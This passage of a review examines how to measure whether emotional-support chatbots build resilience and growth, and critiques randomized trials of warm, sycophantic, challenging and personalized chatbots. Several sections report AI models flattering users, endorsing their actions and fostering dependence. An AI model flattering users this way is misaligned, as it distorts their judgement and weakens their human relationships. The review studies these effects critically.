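The term dates from 1979, when George Howard and colleagues evaluated a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard argued that they had learned to notice their own dogmatism.

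A chatbot that coached well could have the same effect. Suppose Ruth rates her ability to speak up at 4 out of 6 in the first week. Rehearsing with the chatbot shows her how often she backs down, so in week four she gives herself a 3, even though she has improved. Howard's remedy, the "then-test", is to ask her in week four to rate her first-week self again by her new standards. If she now rates her first-week self at 2, her current 3 is a one-point gain.

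The then-test brings back the problem of hindsight. Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved may remember their past selves as worse than they were. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that there is not yet a valid way to distinguish a change in people's standards from faulty memory, so it ignored any discrepancy smaller than a tenth of the scale.

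Random assignment cancels out response shift that affects both groups equally, but not shift caused by the chatbot itself. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing four trials of treatments for insomnia, loss of meaning after cancer, and depression in people with diabetes. They expected response shift to occur only in the treated groups and to change the results substantially. They found it in every treated group and some of the control groups, but it barely changed the results. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* reports larger effects after a then-test adjustment, so the problem may be worse where a programme teaches people to observe themselves. In either case, facts that don't depend on a person's internal standards, such as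 whether Ruth still works every Saturday, are a useful check.

### Resilience as a trait and as an outcome

The usual resilience questionnaires measure resilience as a trait that a person has more or less of at any time. On the Brief Resilience Scale, for example, people rate whether they tend to recover quickly from hard times. Such scales are inexpensive and give immediate results. When a trial reports a gain in resilience, as the trial of the wellbeing app Flourish did, the gain is usually a higher score on one of these scales. The score reflects a person's own opinion of how they cope, so a chatbot that told a user every evening how strong she was might raise it without changing how she handled being turned down.

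The alternative is to wait for something to go wrong and observe how the person does. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, propose this for chatbots that give emotional support over weeks or months. They would track four capacities: regulating emotions, coping actively, making decisions one stands behind, and staying connected to other people. They would combine these into a single capability score, and compare it with a prediction:

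resilience residual = observed capability − capability expected given earlier capability and stress

The expected score comes from data on many people. As an invented example, suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and stress from 0 to 10, and that the following rule fits the population:

expected score = 6 + 0.9 × earlier score − 1.5 × stress

| User | Earlier score | Stress | Expected score | Observed score | Residual |
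|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, whose manager refuses and cuts her hours | 60 | 8 | 48 | 54 | +6 |
| Lena, who loses a job | 80 | 8 | 66 | 62 | −4 |
| Omar, who has a quiet month | 60 | 0 | 60 | 63 | +3 |

Ruth lost six points but was still resilient, because most people in her position would have lost twelve. Lena ended the month with a higher score than Ruth but coped worse than expected. A simple before-and-after comparison would count both as failures and rank Omar first.

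Wang and colleagues' formula averages the residual over all of a user's sessions, including quiet ones, so it produces a score even for someone like Omar, who had nothing to recover from. A chatbot whose users had an easy year could get a good average by making them a little more capable, or by luck. Researchers could measure resilience more clearly by counting only hard months, or by checking whether one chatbot's advantage over another grew as stress increased. Either method would need many more users, because serious setbacks are rare.

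Measuring stress is another weak point. If Ruth rates her own stress, a chatbot that agrees that her manager behaved outrageously may lead her to rate it 10. Her expected score then falls to 45 and her residual rises to +9, although she has coped no better. A sycophantic chatbot could look good for this reason alone. Researchers could reduce the bias by scoring events from a fixed list, so that every user whose employer cuts their hours gets the same stress score. They would also need to allow for a chatbot's effect on which events happen. A chatbot that coaches people to confront their managers will expose some of them to refusals that a soothing chatbot would have helped them put off.

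Something other than the chatbot may have caused a positive residual, so Wang and colleagues call for long randomized comparisons of chatbots among users who face similar stress.

### What researchers measure now

Wang and colleagues want developers to evaluate emotional-support chatbots on four timescales and report each result separately, so that a good score on one cannot hide a bad score on another.

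| Timescale | What to examine | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Empathy, sound help, absence of flattery, respect for the user's decisions | Does the reply sympathize without endorsing another delay? |
| One conversation | Change in the user's sense of control and readiness to act | Does she finish with a date for the talk? |
| Weeks or months | Capability, reliance on the chatbot, ties to other people, resilience | Does she recover after a refusal? |
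| The end of the service | Distress when a model changes or shuts down, and whether the user finds other support | Whom does she talk to if the company retires the model? |

They would measure reliance as the share of difficult emotional episodes that a person takes to the chatbot. If Ruth had 20 bad evenings and talked to the chatbot on 15, a friend on three and nobody on two, her reliance would be 0.75. They don't treat a high figure as harmful in itself, since someone may rely on a tool by choice and keep control of their decisions. They would interpret it alongside changes in capability and access to human support.

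Their paper also includes a short proof that no set of ratings and within-conversation changes can determine whether users become more or less capable afterwards.

Wang and colleagues searched a preprint archive for papers on emotional-support chatbots and AI companions, and coded a random sample of 91 to see what researchers measure. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 (95%) aimed mainly at relief (making the user feel better). Two aimed at both relief and capability, and one at the capability of human peer counsellors. None of the 91 measured users' capability as an outcome or followed users over the long term, though 21 covered more than one session.

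The audit is a rough guide because AI models coded the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so they would have missed a follow-up that appeared only in the body of a paper. The search also missed most clinical research. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 132 studies from computing and psychology databases. Its tables cite 20 works that measured resilience, self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to act) or similar strengths, and 45 that measured reductions in problems such as depression and anxiety. So researchers do sometimes measure these strengths, though usually not for long. Among the 19 studies that stated how long people used the chatbot, two to four weeks was the most common period, and only a few lasted six months.

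### Comfort-zone expansion

Comfort-zone expansion appears to have no standard scale. The closest items in Ryff's growth questionnaire measure whether people want to try new ways of doing things and whether they enjoy new situations that upset their habits. But a comfort zone can widen without a liking for novelty. A shy man who hates parties but now goes to one a month has widened his comfort zone, yet he could still score low on these items.

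Clinicians who treat phobias and anxiety have better tools. In a behavioural approach test, a therapist asks someone who fears dogs to get as near to one as they can, from standing at the door to stroking it, and records the last step they manage. This measures what people do, though only for one fear and with a therapist watching. The broader Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale asks separately about fear and avoidance in 24 situations, including talking to someone in authority. Asking separately is useful because, by the definition used here, a person's comfort zone has widened if they avoid less, even if their fear stays the same.

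A developer could combine the two methods. At the start, Ruth would list ten situations she avoids, from asking a colleague to swap a shift to refusing her manager outright. Three and six months later, she would report which of them she had entered, how she had managed, and whether she had needed to use the chatbot during them. If the number she had entered rose from two to five and was still five at six months, that would be good evidence of a lasting change, provided that similar people without the chatbot had gained less. The list would need checking, since some situations arise more often than others and some are worth avoiding.

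In *Motivating Personal Growth by Seeking Discomfort* (2022), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether seeking discomfort helps people, in five experiments with 2,163 adults. The activities included improvisation classes, expressive writing and reading opposing political views. The researchers told some participants to aim to feel uncomfortable and to take the feeling as a sign of progress. These participants engaged more with the activity than those given standard instructions, and felt they had achieved more. This result is encouraging for coaching chatbots, which could easily give the same instruction. But Frazier and colleagues found feelings of progress unreliable, and the experiments did not show that participants entered a wider range of situations months later.

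Pninit Russo-Netzer and Geoffrey Cohen tested an intervention closer to everyday life in *If you're uncomfortable, go outside your comfort zone* (2023). Their "stretch" intervention had people do something outside their usual routine, and it raised life satisfaction among those who were relatively unhappy beforehand. However, life satisfaction is a hedonic outcome, and someone can feel better after one unusual weekend but then go back to avoiding what they avoided before.

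### How much challenge is enough

If some discomfort helps and too much drives people away, there should be a best amount in between. Fabes (2026), in *Synthetic Resonance*, calls this "productive friction". Friction, written κ, is the degree to which an AI introduces challenge, novelty or views that differ from the user's. Growth is supposed to happen only within a band:

κ_min < κ < κ_max

Below the band, the conversation is too comfortable to change anything, and above it, the user resists or leaves. Fabes also says the system should reduce friction when a user shows distress and restore it once the user is steady. Riva and Pedreschi propose a similar AI that switches between a predictable mode and a growth mode, though they describe their framework as "non-operational".

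If a user named Tomas lost his wife on Sunday, almost any challenge would be too much for him this week, so κ_max would be close to zero and the band might not exist. Fabes's rule gives the right answer here because Tomas would be plainly distressed, and the system would stop pushing him. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion, citing research that people under acute or uncontrollable stress need validation and emotional support.

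The same rule could fail badly for Ruth. She becomes distressed whenever the conversation with her manager approaches, as people do when they are about to face something they fear. If the chatbot eases off each time, she learns that showing distress makes the task go away, and the relief reinforces her avoidance. Exposure therapy counters this pattern by keeping people in contact with what they fear, at a level they have agreed to, until they find they can manage.

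Whether a person can do anything about the cause of their distress, as Ruth can and Tomas cannot, is a better guide to the right amount of friction than distress alone. How long the pattern has lasted also matters, since repeated reassurance can keep depressive rumination going, according to evidence Wang and colleagues cite.

Fabes offers no data for the band and is unclear about what happens at its edges. The paper uses "hyper-resonant collapse" for a state in which the AI mirrors the user completely. That ought to mean too little friction, but the paper's diagram puts the collapse above the upper limit. More seriously, no result can count against the theory if researchers decide whether friction was in the band by checking whether the user grew.

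Fabes does suggest a fair test, in which researchers vary the amount of challenge, keep the chatbot's tone and responsiveness the same, and see whether outcomes rise and then fall as challenge increases. Researchers would have to define friction in advance, for instance as the number of times per session that the chatbot disagrees or sets a task, and test at least three levels of it, because a comparison of two cannot reveal a peak. They would also have to separate people like Tomas from people like Ruth, because averaging their results might make a moderate amount of friction look best even if it suited neither.

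### Estimating scores from what people write

Questionnaires take time, and many users ignore them. Chatbot companies already hold a large record of what people write, so it is tempting to let a model read the conversations and estimate each person's score. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper written mostly at Google, discuss this as one way to follow users over time. (Automated scoring of a chatbot's replies is a separate matter, because it grades the model and not the person.)

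The main advantage of analyzing text from many sessions is that it can reveal a trend. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a serious and lasting problem. A system that counts words but ignores dates would treat both cases the same.

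However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are at best weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts. People don't write down everything they feel, so a psychological state may be present even if the text shows no sign of it. If Ruth stops mentioning her manager, she may have solved the problem, given up on it, or started talking to her sister instead. The chatbot's own style could also distort the estimate. If it often talks about boundaries and growth, users may pick up the vocabulary, and a model reading the transcripts could mistake this for development.

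Culture is another source of error. Mitchell and colleagues note a Western bias in the underlying scales, and Gong and colleagues' review supports them, since 67 of the 109 scales it examined came from the United States and 30 from Europe. Ryff's autonomy scale, for example, gives a higher score to people who seldom change their minds when friends or family disagree. In a family that makes important decisions together, a person who functions well may get a low score.

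Researchers usually check a text-based estimate against the questionnaire it is meant to replace. If 40% of the variation in a three-item growth score reflects real differences in growth, even a perfect estimate of a person's growth would correlate with that score at only about 0.63, the square root of 0.40. A model whose estimates correlated with the score more strongly than that would be reproducing some of the questionnaire's errors. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations together with separate measures of how users are doing, and to treat the chatbot as an intervention whose effects on users need testing.

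## Trials that vary how the AI behaves towards people

The usual way to test an intervention is to assign people to it at random. Suppose a company finds that people who talk to its chatbot for an hour a day are lonelier than people who use it for five minutes. The chatbot may be making them lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the company can't tell which by collecting more data of the same kind. If it instead assigns people at random to different versions of the chatbot, the groups start out alike except for chance. A later difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the chatbots, provided that similar people stay in each group until the end.

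In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to the revised paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Because people chose how much to use the chatbot, this link does not show that it did harm.

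Most of these trials compare versions of a chatbot, and few include a group that doesn't use a chatbot. Such comparisons can help a developer choose between two versions, but they can't show whether both versions help people or both harm them.

### A month with a warm or a distant chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to be the user's friend. They recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

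Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's manner with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and a steering vector is an extra list that researchers add at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply encouraged a relationship with the user, for example through jokes, confidences or claims to have feelings, and the other was distant. They then multiplied the vector by a number, λ, set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model warmer, negative values made it more distant, and 0 left its behaviour unchanged.

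Steering is harder for users to undo than a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points. The vector also increased sycophancy, which rose from 37% to 89% in tests over a slightly wider range, from λ = −1.5 to 1.5. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

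After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By session 20 the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. If those rates had continued, the advantage would have disappeared about 12 sessions later, though nobody tested this. Participants found the warm and distant models about equally helpful throughout.

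First impressions therefore overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. This is a smaller change than in the worked example about Ruth, where the challenging style overtook the soothing one. The warm model was still more engaging at session 20, so a developer who chose by engagingness would still have picked it.

People liked the models most, and became most attached to them, when warmth was set to about λ = 0.5, but λ = 1 put them off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28 and newer models tended to be warmer, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

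Each week, participants rated statements about attachment. Those who used warm models scored 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and 2 to 3 points higher on reliance and on comfort with sharing personal thoughts. Over the month, participants felt less and less understood, but their sadness at the end of the week increased. Most of that increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the model.

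Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a distant one would produce one more case of this pattern. They call the pattern a signal of dependency, which is a strong term for a classification that depends only on whether each person's two trend lines slope up or down. A very slight rise in sadness and a very slight fall in enjoyment are enough to qualify. In a behavioural test, 44% of participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the model, but the rates for warm and distant models did not differ significantly.

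Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and distant models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small effects over four weeks. Warm models improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over time and did not lead to better emotional or social health.

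Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. Those who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the others, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). The topic caused this difference, but the comparison does not show whether talking about problems did harm or debating policy did good.

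A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with the AI and completed the questionnaires again about a month later. People who had debated policy for a month were 0.09 standard deviations better off than this group, and people who had discussed their lives were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had the emotional conversations missed an opportunity to benefit but were not directly harmed.

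This conclusion is less secure because participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. People who agree to daily sessions may have steadier routines than people who agree to a single one, and so might have done better anyway. Also, the published confidence interval for the gain from policy debates, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on the estimate of 0.09, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

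### Three weeks of agreement, neutrality or challenge

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closest to comparing Ruth's two chatbots. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics where simple agreement could do damage, because each involved something possibly unwise that a person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

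All three versions used GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to agree with and support the user. The model tends to flatter people by default, so the neutral version needed a second step that removed any validation from its draft replies. The challenging version had the neutral instructions plus a hidden exchange, inserted before the conversation, in which the user appeared to ask the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

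People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend noticeably less time with other people, but they moved closer to preferring the AI to friends and family as a source of advice (d = 0.19).

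Ibrahim and colleagues think that sycophantic AI makes human company seem worse by comparison. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups. The researchers did not randomize how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and social satisfaction. But a separate experiment with 592 people supports part of the explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (d = 0.18).

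The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance, but as an exploratory outcome. The primary outcomes that they measured before and after the three weeks did not change significantly. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one had little effect on how understood people felt by others (d = −0.08), their intellectual humility (d = 0.01), or how favourably they rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06). People who used the sycophantic AI did not differ in emotional wellbeing from those who used either of the others.

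The challenging AI is most relevant to the case for pushback. Compared with the sycophantic AI, it left people feeling less understood and in a worse mood after each session. They also found the conversations less helpful, had weaker intentions of acting on the advice and were less certain of their own views, though less certainty may be an improvement for someone about to do something unwise. The main text compares the challenging AI only with the sycophantic one, so it does not show whether challenge did people more good than neutrality or no AI at all. Ibrahim and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could make both comparisons.

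Even a clear result would apply only to pushback that points out flaws in someone's reasoning. Ruth's reasoning may be good, but her problem is that she dreads the conversation. Asking her to name a date and letting her practise with a manager who refuses is a different kind of pushback.

In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice.

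Most people who tried a challenging chatbot did not choose it, so many users might not turn on the opt-in coaching mode that Anderson and colleagues propose. But the conversations lasted only three turns each. Kirk and colleagues found that people warmed to a distant chatbot over several weeks, so users might choose differently if a provider asked them after a month with each style.

### Effects of a single conversation

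Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do when asked for personal advice. In experiments where participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic AI made them more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict, and keener to keep using the model. Developers who rewarded return visits would therefore favour the sycophantic version.

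These are intentions, and someone who is unwilling to apologize at first may do so a few days later. The mechanism is also uncertain. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The model gave the hobby group suggestions too, and 59.5% said they had followed them. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice.

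People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, but by the follow-up the two groups had about the same wellbeing. The trial measured how people felt but not whether the problem had improved, so it could have missed some benefits. For example, someone who finally has a difficult conversation with a parent may have done the right thing and still feel no happier two weeks later.

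The trial also shows why a control group matters. Participants who followed the AI's advice gained more in wellbeing than those who did not, even in the hobby group, where the advice concerned leisure. This may be because people who are ready to change their lives are more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Without the hobby group, a company could easily present the difference as proof that its advice works. About 6–8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up, but the rate was much the same in every group. Because the hobby group had also talked to an AI, ruling out harm from both kinds of conversation would require a further group that had not.

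### Personalization and companionship

A chatbot that remembers a user could, in principle, notice that the user is on the ninth draft of the same sentence. Researchers have so far tested simpler kinds of personalization and found mostly small effects. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model participants' questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, the personalized groups had slightly better wellbeing than people given unpersonalized advice, but no better than people who had chatted about hobbies. Kirk and colleagues found that giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on emotional or social health.

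*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, focused on personalization. It analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, but by about the same amount with every version. Personalization also had no significant effect on self-efficacy, which people need to do things they have been avoiding.

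Participants who used the version without information, or the one with memories, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those who used the questionnaire-based version did not show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person, and so more like a substitute for one. That does not explain why people who used the version with no memory showed a similar decline. Every participant used a chatbot, so the decline might also have come from answering questions about relationships for five days.

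Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include people who used no chatbot for the study. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games, and checked screenshots to make sure they did. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one week and again after two, the Replika users reported wanting company and support more than the word-game players did, but by day 21 the difference had disappeared. It may have been an early sign that the chatbot encouraged people to seek company, or that it left them wanting more of it. The researchers could not tell which from the questionnaire.

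### How many people a trial needs

A null result can mean that a chatbot has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

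The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| True effect (d) | People needed per group | People to recruit if 15% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | about 470 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | about 1,880 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | about 7,530 |

Guingrich and Graziano ended with groups of 78 and 77 people. By this formula, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45, which would be large for ten minutes a day with an app. Their trial makes a dramatic effect of Replika on loneliness unlikely but gives little information about a modest one. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each type of voice or text, which gave them the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.22. Their null result is therefore compatible with an effect of 0.1, which could still matter if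 hundreds of millions of people use such products.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If Ibrahim and colleagues' four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 340 people, and an estimate had to exceed roughly 0.15 to count as significant. If the true effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction were 0.1, the trial would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, and whenever it did, the estimate would have been at least 50% too high. The reported 0.20 may be right, but a repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller effect.

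A trial needs fewer people if researchers adjust for how each person was doing at the start. If scores before and after correlate at r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts it roughly in half. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment and also randomized warmth, topic and memory independently, so each participant contributed to all three comparisons. This helps explain their narrow intervals.

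Other features of a trial raise the number of people it needs. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, although the formula gives only about 180. They wanted 90% power, and they used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing several outcomes, any of which could look significant by chance. Noisy questionnaires, such as Ryff and Keyes's short growth scale, raise the number further.

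Such trials are expensive for a university but not for a large AI company. Guingrich and Graziano paid each participant a base rate of $110. At that rate, paying two groups of 6,400 people each would cost about $1.4 million. A company that randomized its existing users would not have to pay most of them.

### Dropout

A large sample does not prevent bias if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose a challenging chatbot and a soothing one both have no effect, and users of each average 50 on a coping scale with a standard deviation of 10. The challenging chatbot annoys people who are already having a hard time, and a fifth of its users, who average 40, leave. Those who remain average 52.5, compared with 50 for the soothing chatbot. The challenging chatbot appears to have improved coping by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is more than the effect of sycophancy on social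 satisfaction.

The remedy is to follow up everyone, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and to analyse them in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Luettgau and colleagues did well on follow-up, as about 95% of their participants returned. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between groups. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% of the people who started and analysed only those who finished. Guingrich and Graziano lost 15% and also analysed only those who finished.

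Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, and their statistical method included people with missing answers. Still, 15.7% of people with an AI failed to complete every session, while 10% of those without one missed a survey. The group without an AI had only two surveys to complete, so the people who remained in it may have been less patient or less committed. Comparisons between AI and no AI are therefore somewhat less reliable than comparisons between the three versions of the AI.

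Payment keeps people in a trial but makes it less like ordinary life. The participants who warmed to a distant chatbot were earning £12 an hour plus bonuses, and some might otherwise have quit early. Such a trial estimates how a chatbot affects people who keep using it. To learn what would happen after a public release, a developer would also need to let people quit and then find out how those who quit were doing.

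### What the trials measured

The trials that followed people over time mostly measured loneliness, mood, symptoms and attachment to the chatbot. None reported a result for personal growth, emotional resilience or comfort-zone expansion.

| Trial | People and duration | What varied | Group without AI | Closest reported outcome to growth or resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; four weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | No; one-session comparison group, not randomized | None |
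| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; three weeks | Agreement, neutrality or challenge | Yes | Intellectual humility: no significant effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981; four weeks | Text or voice, type of conversation | No | None |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302; one conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies, style of advice | No | Acting on advice: 75.6% against 59.5% |
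| Akbulut and colleagues | 992; five days | Personalization | No | Self-efficacy: no significant effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183; three weeks | Replika or word games | Yes | None |

Intellectual humility and self-efficacy are related to growth, but neither is a substitute for it. A person can admit to being wrong more often without developing in any other way, and can feel more capable without attempting anything new. Acting on advice is closer to comfort-zone expansion because it involves doing something, but the advice could be to go to bed earlier as easily as to confront a manager.

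There is therefore stronger evidence for the downsides of chatbots that please users than for the benefits of chatbots that challenge them. No result yet shows that a general-purpose chatbot made people more resilient by challenging them. Trials of purpose-built wellbeing apps have measured resilience more directly, and experiments in which people give up AI address the missing comparison with people who don't use a chatbot.

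Adding better outcome measures to trials like these would be fairly easy. Kirk and colleagues already asked roughly 2,000 people 23 questions about their emotional and social health, and Ryff's nine-item growth scale would have taken a few minutes more. Answers to most of its items probably wouldn't change within a month, so researchers would also need to follow up later. Guingrich and Graziano did this four weeks after their trial ended, and 133 of the 155 people who had finished it replied. The researchers could also have used that survey to ask participants which situations they had stopped avoiding.

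## Trials of chatbots designed to strengthen users

Some developers have built chatbots to make people more resilient, more sociable or better at pursuing their goals. These should be the chatbots most likely to strengthen their users. The trial most relevant to resilience tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, and found a small gain, measured only by students' ratings of themselves.

### The Flourish trial

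Flourish is an app built around Sunnie, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini during the trial. Users record how they feel, talk to Sunnie, and receive a suggested activity, such as writing in a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The app rewards them with badges and sends a weekly report on their moods.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the app or a waitlist, and asked the app group to use it at least two days a week for six weeks. The paper reports average use of 3.49 days a week, but its figures for the three two-week periods work out to about 2.6. All of these usage figures are self-reported.

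Students completed the Brief Resilience Scale, which runs from 6 to 30, at the start and end of the trial. The app group's average rose from 18.67 to 19.31, while the waitlist group's fell from 19.04 to 18.73. The app group therefore gained 0.95 points relative to the waitlist group, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because it had started slightly lower, it finished only 0.58 points ahead.

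Cachia and colleagues tested whether the two groups' scores diverged over time. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect.

| Outcome | Standardized coefficient (β) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Positive affect (pleasant moods) | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Belonging on campus | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| Loneliness | −0.03 | 0.040 |
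| Mindfulness | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| Closeness to the university | 0.04 | 0.072 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant moods) | not given | 0.933 |

These coefficients are on a different scale from d. If the analysis coded the two groups as −1 and +1, as the paper's other figures imply, a β of 0.04 for resilience means the groups' scores moved apart by about 0.16 standard deviations over the six weeks. That effect is small but might still be worthwhile for an app that takes 5 to 20 minutes a week.

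The paper's text and table report slightly different results for resilience. The text gives an unstandardized coefficient of 0.11 (p = 0.047), while the table gives 0.12 (p = 0.036). The effect is nearly the same size in both, but both p-values are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Cachia and colleagues mention correcting for this only in their analyses of whether the app worked better for some students than for others. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.006 for the eight outcomes above, and none of their p-values is that low. But chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in eight on average, and the trial produced six. The outcomes overlap, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, but something probably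 shifted how students answered. The evidence for that general shift is stronger than the evidence for an effect on resilience in particular.

The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or academic self-efficacy. Cachia and colleagues suggest this was because students used it little and most were well to begin with. Another possibility is that the students' coping did not improve much. Someone who copes better with exams might find them less stressful, although a resilient person could feel just as much stress and recover sooner.

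Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### Boosting and buffering

Cachia and colleagues distinguish between boosting an outcome, where an app's users improve, and buffering it, where users hold steady while people without the app get worse. Mindfulness is an example of buffering. On a 30-point scale, it fell from 15.4 to 13.7 in the waitlist group during the term, but only from 15.2 to 15.0 in the app group. They class resilience as boosted, although about a third of the difference between the groups came from the waitlist group's decline.

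A developer who surveyed only the app's users would have missed the buffering and concluded that the app did nothing for mindfulness. The developer would also have overestimated the app's effect on loneliness, which fell by 0.48 points among its users and by 0.20 points among people on the waitlist.

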